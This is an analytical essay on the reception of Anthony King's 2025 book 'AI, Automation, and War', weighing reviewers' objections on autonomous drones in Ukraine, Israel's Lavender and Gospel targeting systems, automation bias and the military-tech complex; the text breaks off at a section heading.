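# Reception and criticism of Anthony King's "AI, Automation, and War"

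## What the book argues and who has responded to it

Anthony King's *AI, Automation, and War: The Rise of a Military-Tech Complex* is a study of how armed forces use artificial intelligence. Princeton University Press published it on 19 August 2025. King (2025) argues that AI will help soldiers plan, find targets and run cyber operations, but will not replace commanders or combatants. King, a sociologist, is professor of war studies at the University of Exeter and wrote earlier books on military command and urban warfare. He has advised the armed forces for more than two decades, according to the notes to the Intelligence Squared podcast interview *Is AI About to Automate War?* (2025).

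King argues against a widespread expectation that machines will soon take over fighting or command decisions from people. Campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots warn of weapons that choose whom to kill. In 2021 Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher urged decision-makers to limit AI so that no computer could start a war by itself. Yossi Goldberg notes in a review for an Israel Defense Forces journal that King takes up this warning. In response, King examines what armed forces have done with AI over the past decade and asks whether any of it suggests that war is becoming automated.

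King's evidence comes largely from interviews with officers, officials, think-tank researchers and technology-company staff in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Amer Alnajar, in a short notice of the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, puts the number of interviewees at 126, while Ioannis Kalpouzos's review in Jacobin, *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), gives 123. Muhanad Seloom (2025), reviewing the book in the Doha Institute's journal Hikama, reports that King chose these countries because the United States and Israel lead in the military use of AI, Britain shows how a middling NATO power copes, and interviews were far easier to get in all three than in Russia or China.

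King made an earlier version of this argument in *Digital Targeting* (2024), a journal article in which he argued that scholars pay too much attention to lethal autonomous weapons and too little to the use of AI in military intelligence. He extends the argument in the book but forecasts only about five years ahead, to roughly 2030.

### Six premises

His case comes down to six claims:

1. Current AI finds patterns in data but does not exercise judgement.
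2. Command and close combat require judgement, and good data for training a machine to do them hardly exist.
3. Armed forces therefore use AI to process information for planning, targeting and cyber operations.
4. People still make the decisions.
5. AI works in war only if civilian technicians join officers in headquarters, and this is creating a "military-tech complex".
6. Individual strikes get faster while campaigns get slower.

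King calls today's technology "second-generation AI", meaning machine learning that finds statistical patterns in large data sets, whereas older programs followed rules that people had written. Such software is very good at recognising things but poor at reinterpreting an ambiguous situation, according to the summary in India's World's *AI, Automation, and War*. To support the point, King reviews commercial products such as Amazon's recommendation engine and Tesla's autopilot, and concludes that AI more often assists people than replaces them. He extends the judgement to ChatGPT and other large language models, according to Nimra Javed, a researcher at a Pakistani strategic-studies centre, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*.

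As Goldberg explains the argument, it is hard to train a model to decide whether to go to war because there are too few past decisions to learn from, whereas a shop has millions of purchases. In war, there is also an enemy who wants the software to fail. King's example is the attack of 7 October 2023, when Hamas knocked out cameras and sensors along the Gaza border. Without enough data, Israel's targeting algorithm could not produce new targets when the army most needed them.

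King was blunter about close combat in *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare*, a newspaper-style piece from June 2025. He accused Britain's strategic defence review of greatly exaggerating what AI can do. Even if drone swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with one another) appear, he wrote, they will still need programmers and operators behind the front. He pointed to the roughly 300,000 Ukrainian and 400,000 Russian combat troops then in the field. Those numbers show that both armies still need a great many soldiers, but they are weaker evidence about what machines will be able to do in 2030.

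**What armed forces use AI for.** Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems are easy to confuse. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Britain's Brimstone missile can search an area that its operators assign, find a tank there and destroy it, according to Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Nobody approves the attack on that particular tank. Bronk, who was discussing Ukraine and not King's book, called the missile the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in that war so far, in *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*. A decision-support system would find the same tank in drone video, show it to an officer, perhaps suggest a weapon, and leave the officer to decide.

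King holds that military AI consists mostly of decision support. Planning, targeting and cyber operations each get a chapter, and together these fill about fifty of the 184 pages before the notes, according to the table of contents. For planning, he describes models that predict the outcome of a battle from data about the two armies. For targeting, he describes Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to analyse aerial video. In Seloom's retelling, Maven's software learned to sort objects in the video into 38 classes, such as people and vehicles, and gave useful results against Islamic State within eight months, but people still had to prepare the data and interpret the output. King also counts the British Army's search for COVID cases in Liverpool in 2020 as targeting. This unusual example illustrates his argument because the soldiers were searching a mass of data for a few people,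 without using weapons.

The cyber chapter makes similarly modest claims for AI. The Indian military historian Kaushik Roy reports in StrategyPage's *Book Review* that attacks using AI have disrupted both sides in Ukraine without destroying either's military power.

In Roy's summary, it is the commander who has to judge the political consequences of a strike, negotiate with diplomats and persuade superiors. King goes further. In a line that Alnajar quotes, he writes that even when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice".

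That sets a low bar for deciding. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias, and an officer who does this has still formally decided. Meaningful human oversight requires a reviewer with the time, information and authority to reject what the machine proposes. Premise 4 could therefore hold if a formal decision is enough but fail if meaningful oversight is required. Alnajar and Kalpouzos both target this gap.

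**Technicians in headquarters.** Military software needs constant adjustment as the data and the problems change. Goldberg singles out King's detailed account of the group that located the Russian general Valery Gerasimov in Ukraine in May 2022. Soldiers ran the operational side, while civilians in the headquarters developed the software and fixed faults as they arose. King therefore rejects the fashionable phrase "human-machine teaming", which treats software as the soldier's teammate. He prefers "military-tech teaming", in which officers and civilian technicians are the team and the software is their tool. (Roy's review has King recommending human-machine teams, which gets this backwards.)

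The military-tech complex is the same arrangement at the scale of institutions. It is an alliance of armed forces, defence ministries and technology companies that supplies data, software and expertise during operations. King models the term on the military-industrial complex of the last century and expects the new alliance to become as powerful. The companies include Microsoft, Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX. SpaceX owns Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine's army came to depend on, and King uses Elon Musk's control over it to show how much leverage a private supplier can gain. Lawrence Freedman and Franz-Stefan Gady, two of the best-known reviewers, are both particularly interested in this half of the book.

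King disputes the prediction, common in writing on AI, that war will be fought "at the speed of light". He accepts it for individual strikes but expects campaigns to be slow. When sensors can detect everything, he argues, troops can move only after destroying the enemy's surveillance, which takes a long exchange of fire. His main example is the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut from July 2022 to May 2023, where Roy compares the fighting to Verdun and Stalingrad. At sea, King expects ships to become much more vulnerable because AI can track them in real time for long-range missiles.

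Some of these claims could hold even if others fail. The forecast that machines will not take over rests on premises 1 and 2, and better AI could prove it wrong. The claim about the military-tech complex could still hold, because an army with far more capable software might depend on its suppliers even more. Premise 6 relies heavily on the war in Ukraine, where the front is also slow for other reasons, including shortages of men and shells.

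### The reception

At least eleven publications have reviewed the book. Freedman covered it for Foreign Affairs in March 2026, Gady for Survival, and Noah Sylvia, who studies military command systems and emerging technology at RUSI, for the members-only RUSI Journal. Choice, a magazine for academic librarians, highly recommended it. Other reviewers include Kalpouzos, who wrote for a socialist magazine; Goldberg, who has spent 25 years programming and managing software teams; Roy, a historian in Kolkata; Seloom, who teaches critical security studies in Doha; and Alnajar, who is at Kennesaw State University in the United States. A good part of the response has come from outside the three countries King studied.

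Most responses to the book are warm. India's World calls it a modern classic and raises no real objection. Javed is almost as enthusiastic and thinks King "utterly disproves the notion of autonomous fighting", but a five-year forecast cannot disprove that notion. Roy agrees with King about the near future and leaves the distant future open. Goldberg is also persuaded for now, though he wants to see what generative AI changes. Alnajar is the sharpest critic in print. According to the University of Exeter's account of the launch at the National Army Museum in London, the defence researcher Simona Soare suggested that AI might soon shape what a commander thinks in the first place.

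Freedman finds the book "informative and thoughtful", and Gady calls it essential reading for defence professionals. These verdicts circulate mainly as short extracts in sales copy, such as the Portobello Bookshop's listing. Whoever chose the extracts was trying to sell the book, so readers can learn little from them about any reservations the two men had.

The four endorsements under the heading "Reviews" on the publisher's page deserve even less weight, because publishers usually ask for such comments before a book comes out and print the ones they like. Hew Strachan, a historian at St Andrews, praises King for preferring realities to science fiction. Paul D. Williams of George Washington University finds him "ultimately persuasive", and Sarah Kreps of Cornell admires the interviews. Jack Watling of RUSI is less enthusiastic. He places King at the conservative end of opinion on how far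 AI will transform war, and values the book more for its account of the industry and of civil-military relations (premise 5) than for the thesis on the cover. Arab News only reprinted the publisher's description in a books column.

Seloom's review is favourable and among the fullest. He values the interviews, which take the reader inside command rooms and technology laboratories, and he thinks the idea of a military-tech complex gives scholars a new framework for relations between state, army and company. His main complaint is Western bias. China and Russia appear in the book chiefly as rivals whose progress pushed Washington to adopt its own AI strategy, and poorer countries that import the technology do not appear at all. King concedes that his evidence is not comprehensive, but Seloom wanted him to say outright that the conclusions reflect Western armed forces.

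Goldberg notices the same gap but considers it minor, because Chinese and Russian civilian technology is not fundamentally different from Western technology and their armies have therefore probably made no breakthrough that Western ones have missed. This is a fair answer on premises 1 and 2, since a model's limits do not depend on who owns it, but it does not answer the problem for premises 4 and 5. A government can choose to hand more decisions to machines, and Seloom points out that China's party-state tries to fuse civilian and military technology under its own control. A Chinese company may never have the freedom of action that Musk has had in Ukraine, and Beijing would not expect the kind of staff protest that Google faced over its work on Maven.

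Seloom also objects that more advanced language models or autonomous robots could change the situation King describes within a few years, a possibility King himself allows for. Seloom also criticizes King for saying little about ethics and law, including who is responsible for mistakes in Israel's war in Gaza.

The most quoted praise for the book is "A truly thought-provoking tour de force", which booksellers credit to War on the Rocks, an American national-security site. The line comes from a holiday reading list, War on the Rocks (2025), rather than a review. Each contributor to the list recommends a couple of titles, and Amos Fox, who wrote the line, gave King one paragraph. His other choice was *Ground Combat*, in which Ben Connable attacks the idea that technology can replace manpower, so Fox was a sympathetic reader.

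Fox also says that King pleads for caution about handing decisions in war to AI, and that King would allow it only where it does not endanger international law. Other readers found little of this. Kalpouzos describes the book as light on "normative positions". Alnajar writes that King barely touches humanitarian law or accountability and leaves the moral questions to others. Javed mentions a discussion of legal and ethical issues, but her example is the exposed position of civilian technicians in war. Goldberg says that King raises the question of their responsibility without answering it. King's central claim is a prediction that armed forces will not hand over command, rather than advice against it, so the plea looks more like Fox's own conclusion from the book than one of King's main arguments.

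## Does King underrate how fast weapons are becoming autonomous?

King set out his reasons for doubting autonomous weapons well before the book appeared. *AI At War* (King, 2023) is nominally a review of *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre's study of American and Chinese competition in AI, but much of the essay explains why machines would not take over the battlefield.

### Why King doubts the drone swarm

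King's argument begins with how machine learning works. A program runs through a huge number of trials, adjusting the weight it gives to each piece of data until its answers are right. The result is a statistical model of correlations that doesn't capture causes or intentions. King concludes that such software can beat people at narrow mathematical tasks but is brittle, because even a tiny change in the data or the surroundings makes it useless.

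A drone fighting in a city would meet such changes all the time. Soldiers and civilians mix, the situation is fluid, and King sees no obvious data on which anyone could train a swarm reliably. He notes that developers have demonstrated autonomous swarms, but in contrived and controlled settings. Command is also hard for AI, because a commander has to interpret very different kinds of information and balance political factors against military ones. King cites the scholars Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who argue that AI is best at simple decisions with perfect data. He adds that Google and Amazon have better data than anyone and still leave strategy to their managers.

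King is less careful about timeframes in the essay than in the book. In the essay, he complains that enthusiasts have misrepresented what AI might do "in any conceivable future", but by the end he says only that a takeover is very unlikely "in the near future". In the book, he limits his claims to about five years, which makes them much easier to defend.

In *Robot Wars*, a 2024 article on swarms in the Journal of Strategic Studies, King argues that other scholars overestimate what swarms can do, forget how much swarms depend on other weapons, and assume that autonomous weapons will favour the attacker. His cases include the battles for Sadr City and Mosul in Iraq and the early fighting in Ukraine.

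Better AI weakens the claim about capability most and the claim about dependence least. A swarm with perfect software would still carry small charges, run out of battery, and need supplies and repairs, and somebody would still have to occupy the ground afterwards. Roy argues in his review that autonomous machines require logistical support that only a large, experienced human bureaucracy can provide.

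In June 2025, King still held his view, writing in The Conversation that true autonomy was rare in combat and would remain so. He accepted the importance of remotely piloted drones, which he thought had made conventional manoeuvre at the Ukrainian front almost impossible. But he objected to the claim in Britain's defence review that counting people and platforms was an outdated way to measure an army. He put Russian casualties at about 800,000 and Ukrainian casualties at nearly 500,000, while Britain planned to keep its regular forces at 136,000, down from 311,000 in the cold war. Forces of that size could not absorb losses on either scale, whatever their drones could do.

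### Objections from the panel and the reviewers

King read Scharre's later book as a retreat from *Army of None*, in which Scharre had warned that machines might make life-and-death decisions in future wars. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has not retreated very far. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he was still asking whether machines might fight a "flash war", with exchanges so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. But he also said that people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end, which is close to King's view of why troops still matter.

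Simona Soare has run extensive experiments and simulations with armed forces, and came away more impressed by AI than King is. According to the University of Exeter's account of the book launch, she suggested that AI might soon filter data in a way that framed, informed and perhaps even determined a commander's thinking. This could happen even if Premise 2 is right that command requires judgement which machines lack, because the software would only need to control what the commander could see.

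King accepts part of this. According to a summary of his Intelligence Squared interview, he said that companies such as Palantir influence how armed forces understand a war because they build the data maps that officers work from. He compared such data to a map that shapes thinking without determining the outcome. The disagreement is mostly about how far the influence goes. King's comparison is a little too reassuring, since an officer can check a paper map against the ground but may have no independent view of the data that the software left out.

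Another panellist, Rob Bassett Cross, was closer to King's view. He named regulation and the difficulty of generating good battlefield data as the main obstacles to military AI. He also said that Henry V would recognise the muddy struggle on the ground in Ukraine, but that what was happening above it was more like Star Wars.

Nearly all the book's cases also predate generative AI, as Goldberg points out. He does not blame King, because new technology takes time to reach armies, but he thinks somebody will soon have to check whether the newer tools overcome the limits King describes. King does discuss some of these tools. Javed mentions his treatment of Hermes, an experimental language model for military planning, which can generate hypotheses and pull intelligence together but needs people to interpret the results. In the Intelligence Squared interview, King added that generative models cannot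 define what a war is for.

Premise 1, that current AI finds patterns but does not exercise judgement, looks weaker in late 2026 than it did when King wrote. AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and have proved major theorems. Software that became useless at the tiniest change could do neither. Yet Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2026 that leading models were still weak at open-ended research. This unevenness fits premise 2 better than premise 1. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model can practise on vast numbers of problems and learn from its failures. Nobody can check a plan of attack in the same way without carrying it out, and the enemy will behave differently the next time.

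King's interviews cannot support Javed's verdict that King "utterly disproves" autonomous fighting. They are good evidence of what armed forces do with AI today and of what officers expect to do next, but they cannot establish what will be possible in 2030, and the people King interviewed may not know either. Javed praises King for answering those who extrapolate from current trends with the philosopher David Hume's argument that past regularities do not prove what will happen next. That objection applies equally to anyone who assumes that AI will keep improving until it commands armies and to anyone who assumes that armies will go on using AI as they have for the past ten years. King's forecast therefore has to rest on his argument about data and brittleness, with the interviews as support. Roy's phrase for the more distant future, "terra incognita", is more apt than Javed's verdict.

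King does not seem to have replied in print to any reviewer by name. He has kept discussing the argument in interviews, including one in December 2025 for the podcast Revolution in Military Affairs.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Battlefield evidence is easy to misread because a drone can use AI without choosing its target. With terminal guidance, a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, which helps if jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot has still made the choice that matters to King, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon.

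Russia appears to have used a true autonomous weapon on 6 July 2026, when a small winged drone crashed near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this attack and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) calls the strike the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

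None of this coverage is about King, and all of it derives from a single New York Times report of 24 August, which relied heavily on Ukrainian officials and on specialists who had studied the wreckage. The retellings differ on how much control people had. Moffett writes that the drones were completely beyond their operators' control, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes a drone guided entirely by AI. But The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had first directed the aircraft towards a specific location. If so, people chose the area and software chose the target inside it, as with Britain's Brimstone missile. The drone would still be an autonomous weapon.

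King could reasonably argue that the episode supports his view. The war had lasted more than four years before anyone reported such a case, so autonomy was indeed rare. The drone also failed in the sort of way King predicted brittle software would fail in a city. In Moffett's account, it was targeting a fuel canister, miscalculated its flight path and exploded near people running for shelter.

But Russia used the drone anyway. King's argument from training data concerns what it would take to build a *reliable* autonomous weapon. The Russian developers avoided most of the difficulty by training the drone to recognise fuel canisters, which is far easier than telling a soldier from a civilian in a crowd. They then sent this experimental weapon into a city. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets likely amounts to a war crime. An army willing to run that risk can field autonomous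 weapons long before the software is reliable. Premises 1 and 2 don't rule this out, so King's forecast depends on military scruples as well as on the limits of machine learning.

The book's thin coverage of Russia and China does the most harm here. Javed credits King with examining both countries' attitudes to military AI, but the documents in his strategy chapter are American, British and NATO ones, according to unsigned seminar notes on the book. Goldberg excused the gap on the grounds that neither country was likely to have made a technical breakthrough, but the Russian drone did not require one. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that it carried a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia, which is not on sale in Russia but can be bought through resale markets. Russia contributed a higher tolerance for error, which King could hardly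 have learned about from officers in the three countries where he did his interviews.

The spread of piloted drones also makes the move to autonomous ones easier. In *Episode 128*, a discussion with the retired American general David Petraeus about the war, RUSI says that Ukraine makes around eight million drones a year and that unmanned systems now cause nearly 90% of Russia's killed and wounded at the front. King can accept both figures, since a drone with a pilot is not autonomous. But if only one in a hundred of those drones chose its own targets, Ukraine alone would be making 80,000 autonomous weapons a year. Autonomous strikes could remain a small share of the total and still matter a great deal. Ukrainian developers also update their software weekly, which makes it hard to forecast five years ahead.

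Moffett reports that the United Nations and the Red Cross warned in August 2026 that the world was close to letting machines target people autonomously, and that in early September more than 70 states backed moving ahead with negotiations on a treaty to ban such weapons. An effective ban would make King's forecast come true, but brittle software would have little to do with it.

### Will campaigns get slower?

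Premise 6, that strikes get faster while campaigns slow down, has fared better. King expects war to become "a long, slow struggle for small pieces of terrain" (as quoted in the seminar notes) because movement is so exposed. This is consistent with *Robot Wars*, where he denies that autonomous weapons would favour the attacker.

Petraeus agrees with King about what has happened in Ukraine, though he is much more excited about autonomous systems. He thinks traditional armoured manoeuvre has effectively stopped and a dense zone of surveillance and strike drones has replaced it. He concludes that Western armies need a complete overhaul of their doctrine, equipment and training. His account of Ukraine is useful support for King because Petraeus considers the change in warfare revolutionary.

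It is harder to say whether the pattern will hold elsewhere. The seminar notes accept King's account of recent wars but call his forecast more contestable, especially when he extends it to a possible American war with China over Taiwan. Some soldiers expect mobile warfare to return. Major General Curtis Taylor has written an article on adapting armoured formations, titled "The Coming Blitzkrieg", and Scott Rutter and Michael Paul argued in January 2026 that mechanised warfare would still be decisive in the next land war. All three later appeared on the podcast where King had been interviewed.

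Some campaigns have been quick too. Moffett describes a brief American war against Venezuela at the start of 2026, in which US forces used Anthropic's Claude model and captured the country's president. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran that February, American forces hit more targets in the first 100 hours than the coalition against Islamic State had in over six months.

The Iranian figure fits the first half of premise 6, since individual strikes got faster, but Venezuela does not fit the second half. King's mechanism requires two armies that can each see and hit the other, as in Ukraine, and Venezuela could do little of either to the United States. Premise 6 is therefore best read as a claim about land wars between opponents with comparable sensors and firepower, not as a general law about AI and campaigns. With that limit it is plausible, and it would apply to many of the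 wars that European armies are preparing for.

### What would prove King wrong by 2030

King's point that swarms would still need programmers and operators cannot count as a successful prediction, because it will be true of almost any weapon that people build. His stronger claim, that machines will not replace commanders or combatants, is the one worth testing.

The seminar notes suggest a sensible test for command: repeated evidence that AI can make reliable, open-ended decisions in live combat without a deep human organisation behind it. A headquarters that routinely won battles by letting software choose objectives and move units would meet this test, but a language model that drafts plans for a staff officer would not.

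The most relevant measure for weapons is the share of strikes in which software selects the target. More piloted drones or better terminal guidance would not count against King's argument. Routine autonomous target selection along a whole front would cast doubt on it, and King would be clearly wrong if an army could hold that front with a small fraction of today's infantry because machines were doing the fighting. Comparable evidence against premise 6 would be armies repeatedly using AI to break through well-equipped defenders.

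King's forecast about command is more likely to hold than his forecast about weapons. There is still no good way for software to practise command, and few generals are eager to give it up. But an army can decide to use an autonomous weapon that isn't good at judging situations.

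## Do people still decide when AI proposes the targets?

Gaza is the hardest case for King's claim that people still make the decisions (premise 4), because the Israeli army has used two programs there that propose targets. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings, while Lavender marks people, according to Common Dreams. Neither is an autonomous weapon, because an officer approves each target before an attack. King discusses both in his chapter on targeting. Javed accepts his conclusion that they remain under human control, but Alnajar thinks King's own figures are evidence against it.

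### From data to strike

Press reports describe a process with roughly five steps:

1. Officers decide what they are looking for and give the software examples. Lavender learned from data about known militants, although according to Fortune (2024) the data also included some civil defence workers.
2. The software searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for similar patterns.
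3. It proposes candidates. Gospel produces a location, such as a tunnel. Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and somebody has to decide how high a score makes a person a target.
4. An intelligence analyst vets the candidate, and a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", as the NZ Herald describes.
5. Officers locate the target, estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, and approve or refuse it. A program called Where's Daddy? alerts them when a man on Lavender's list returns home, often to his family, according to The Conversation.

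People can reject targets at several points. Raising the minimum score in step 3 removes thousands of names without anyone looking at them. Only the checks in steps 4 and 5 can catch a particular mistake, such as a man who happens to use a militant's old phone, so meaningful human oversight of a strike depends on those checks.

The software saves time in steps 2 and 3. A former military leader who worked on the Israeli systems said that image recognition cut a week's work to 30 minutes. But an analyst still needs as long as before to read the intelligence behind a recommendation. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, saw this as a problem to solve. Yuval Abraham (2024) reports in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972, that the commander had written *The Human-Machine Team* under a pen name and in it called people a bottleneck in both finding and approving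 targets. King rejects the idea of a human-machine team.

### Alnajar's figures

Alnajar's one-paragraph notice in the booknotes of the Journal of Peace Research contains the most serious objection to King's book. King reports that Gospel raised the army's output from between 50 and 100 targets a year to 100 a day. Lavender then raised it to 428 a day, and officers had 20 seconds to confirm that each target was male. Alnajar argues that at that volume and speed, people merely ratify what the algorithm has selected. King's evidence is therefore in tension with his thesis that AI assists people, and Alnajar finds that King never resolves this tension.

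A hundred targets a day is between 365 and 730 times the old rate. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check a day's list of 428 targets in about 2 hours and 23 minutes.

The volume alone does not make careful checking impossible, however. Spending ten minutes on each of 428 names would take about 71 hours of work a day, which nine analysts could do in eight-hour shifts. Spending an hour on each would take 54 analysts. An army with a large intelligence service could find that many people if it wanted to. Alnajar's case therefore depends much more on the 20 seconds spent on each name than on the number of names.

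The figures also come from different sources. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, gave the Gospel numbers in a 2023 interview. His figure of 100 a day referred to the eleven-day war of May 2021, so it implies about 1,100 new targets, not 36,500 in a year. He added that the army attacked about half of the targets Gospel produced. Officers may have rejected the rest, or may just not have got round to them.

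The source of the 428 a day is harder to identify. The number matches the army's statement in November 2023 that it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or just over 428 a day. If that is the source, the number covers everything the army hit, including buildings, and it is a mistake to multiply it by the time spent checking Lavender's names. A safer calculation starts from the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly listed at one point. A single analyst spending twenty seconds on each would need about 206 hours, or 26 working days.

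The 20-second figure comes from Abraham's investigation, which relied on six unnamed intelligence officers with firsthand involvement, according to The Washington Times (2024). One of them said he would spend about that long on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked a name. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

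The Israeli army disputes the central claim. In a reply published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that analysts must examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. In both, software gathers the data and a person approves the target. The accounts differ on what the person does in between, and the article rightly points out that gathering data is not the same as analysing it.

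The most damaging evidence about oversight is that officers checked whether targets were male. According to Ynetnews, the army approved wide use of Lavender after Israeli intelligence tested a random sample of its predictions and found them 90% accurate. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. Confirming that a target was male would remove women from the list but leave every wrongly marked man on it, however long the check took.

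This evidence doesn't show how many names analysts rejected or how much more an officer did before the strike, and it provides little information about later stages of the war. But if the officers' accounts are accurate, step 4 was close to a formality during the weeks they describe.

### Automation bias, or orders?

Alnajar is surprised that King mentions automation bias only once, on page 8, and never applies it to his own cases. That mention comes in a summary of the work of James Johnson, a scholar who agrees with King that machines cannot do a commander's job. Johnson still expects AI to take on command responsibilities, because people overwhelmed with data in a crisis will trust it too much.

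King's scepticism about forecasts does not refute Johnson's argument, which concerns a weakness that people already have. Even if King is right about everything AI lacks, commanders could still defer to it, so war could become automated without better software.

It is less clear than Alnajar suggests that automation bias explains what happened in Gaza. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Pressure differs from bias because an officer under pressure may distrust the machine and still approve the target. One intelligence officer said that superiors were "always pressuring us" for more targets, which seems to describe pressure rather than too much trust in software. Training might reduce bias but would do little about superiors' demands for more targets.

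Experiments suggest that people often defer to AI, but not always. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from AI or from a person. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too heavily. Those with almost none were slightly averse to it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their answers, so we can't infer from the study how Israeli analysts behaved. The results do suggest that an army should worry about officers who have taken a short course on the software and feel that they understand it.

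### Is deferring a choice?

King argues on page 152 that deferring to AI is itself "a collective human choice". Alnajar grants that this is a real sociological insight, but replies that choosing to defer is different from exercising meaningful oversight. He leaves open whether the distinction will still matter once the algorithms set the pace.

If an officer has the authority to reject any target but never does, King can say that the officer, and the organisation that put the officer there, chose to go along with the software, while Alnajar can say that nobody reviewed the targets. A perfect record of approvals supports Alnajar only if the list contains errors, since a careful reviewer of a flawless list would also reject nothing. Lavender's list did contain errors. If one name in ten is wrong, the chance that 50 names in a row are all correct is about half of one percent, so an officer who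 has approved 50 in a row is almost certainly not checking properly.

King's word "choice" also fits this officer badly if the cause is automation bias, because biased officers defer to the AI without deciding to, while believing that they are checking its proposals.

King's answer would be much stronger if a commander knew that the software was wrong about one time in ten and ordered officers to spend no more than 20 seconds on each name. The commander would have weighed speed against error and chosen speed, so it would be wrong to say that the software had taken over. Abraham's sources describe a habit and a lack of required checks, not an order like this.

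But the commander has reviewed the system, not its individual targets. If Lavender wrongly marks a man, nobody with the time and information to notice the mistake looks at his case. Premise 4 therefore holds if it means that people set the policy and remain responsible for it, but on the officers' account of Gaza, it does not hold if it means that a person judges each target. King needs only the weaker version to deny that machines have taken over command, though readers reassured by the phrase "people still decide" probably have the stronger one in mind.

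King's own research contains an example of the stronger kind. In Liverpool, a captain and a staff sergeant mapped COVID infections for a brigade of 2,000 soldiers, using data that included viral traces in waste water. The captain told King that the data "did not line up" and that whole districts, including Everton, were missing. He knew about these gaps and could allow for them. King concludes that human teams mattered more than AI in Liverpool, and the evidence supports him. But the Liverpool case doesn't show that people play the same part wherever an army uses AI for targeting. A mistake there would probably have done no worse than put a testing centre in the wrong place, and the team didn't have to find hundreds of new sites a day.

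### Who answers for a mistake?

Ioannis Kalpouzos argues in his Jacobin review that corporate software is reshaping war while armies keep just enough procedural "human control" to deflect responsibility. He accepts King's description of decision-support systems and agrees that fears of full autonomy are misplaced, but he worries that judgement is becoming automated inside organisations that are still fully staffed.

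This could happen with Lavender. After a wrongful strike, the analyst could say that the army had approved the list, the commander could say that an analyst had confirmed the target, and the software's developers could say that they only supplied a tool. Each statement would be true, and together they would leave nobody to blame. The army relied on the role of its analysts in its reply to Abraham, which makes the claim that "people still decide" convenient for an institution under criticism.

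King's argument partly answers the question, though he does not develop it in this direction. He insists that software is a product of human labour and has no agency, and criticises writers who talk as if it did. On that view, nobody can blame the algorithm, and a commander who authorises an unreliable target list is responsible for the results in the same way as one who orders artillery to fire using a badly drawn map. King does not explain how a court or an army would enforce this responsibility.

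Alnajar's complaint that the book gives little attention to law and accountability is stronger here, because King does report the civilian casualties. The unsigned seminar notes also describe law and ethics as mostly secondary issues for him. King could have discussed the legal risks further. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli army relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that their use risked violating the rule that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. That rule applies to each attack, so an acceptable average across 37,000 names does not satisfy it.

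A reasonable defence of King's thin treatment of law is that he set out to describe what armed forces do, not to judge them. He calls his method historical and empirical, and Kalpouzos mentions the lack of normative positions in a sentence that is largely praise. King, a sociologist, also got officers to talk candidly, which most lawyers cannot do, and others can use the material.

The defence is weak on automation bias, because King's book is about practice, and that includes whether officers check the software's output. Few scholars were better placed than King to ask officers how often they had overruled a machine.

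King came closer to the subject in September 2025, when Adam McCauley interviewed him for Intelligence Squared. According to a summary of the conversation, King said that Lavender had generated 37,000 Hamas targets, but that people made the strategic decision to attack them at a given level of civilian harm. They also discussed automation bias, as a risk that experts in a crisis will implicitly agree to defer to plausible results. That goes further than page 8 of the book, although "implicitly agree" still makes deference sound like a decision.

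McCauley (2026) has since argued in *Promise or peril?*, a British Academy paper, that AI in decision-support systems could fundamentally change how armed forces make calculations about violence and targeting. This could shift the norms and thresholds of war, with serious risks of escalation. He is writing about the same kind of software as King, and his argument does not depend on the software making any decisions itself.

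An army can ask whether each target is worth bombing if it finds 50 a year, but with Lavender's 37,000 names it has to settle on a general rule about how many civilians it will kill for a low-ranking militant. King is right that people made that rule. Without Lavender, though, they would have had far fewer names to apply it to.

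## Is the military-tech complex a new thing, and will it last?

Reviewers who disagree about automation mostly agree that King has identified something important in the military-tech complex. Even Alnajar calls the concept "a genuine contribution". Watling sees the book's "true value" in its account of the complex and thinks scholars have neglected the subject.

The idea follows from premise 3, because an army that uses AI to process information needs somebody to supply the data and the software.

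### What has changed since Eisenhower

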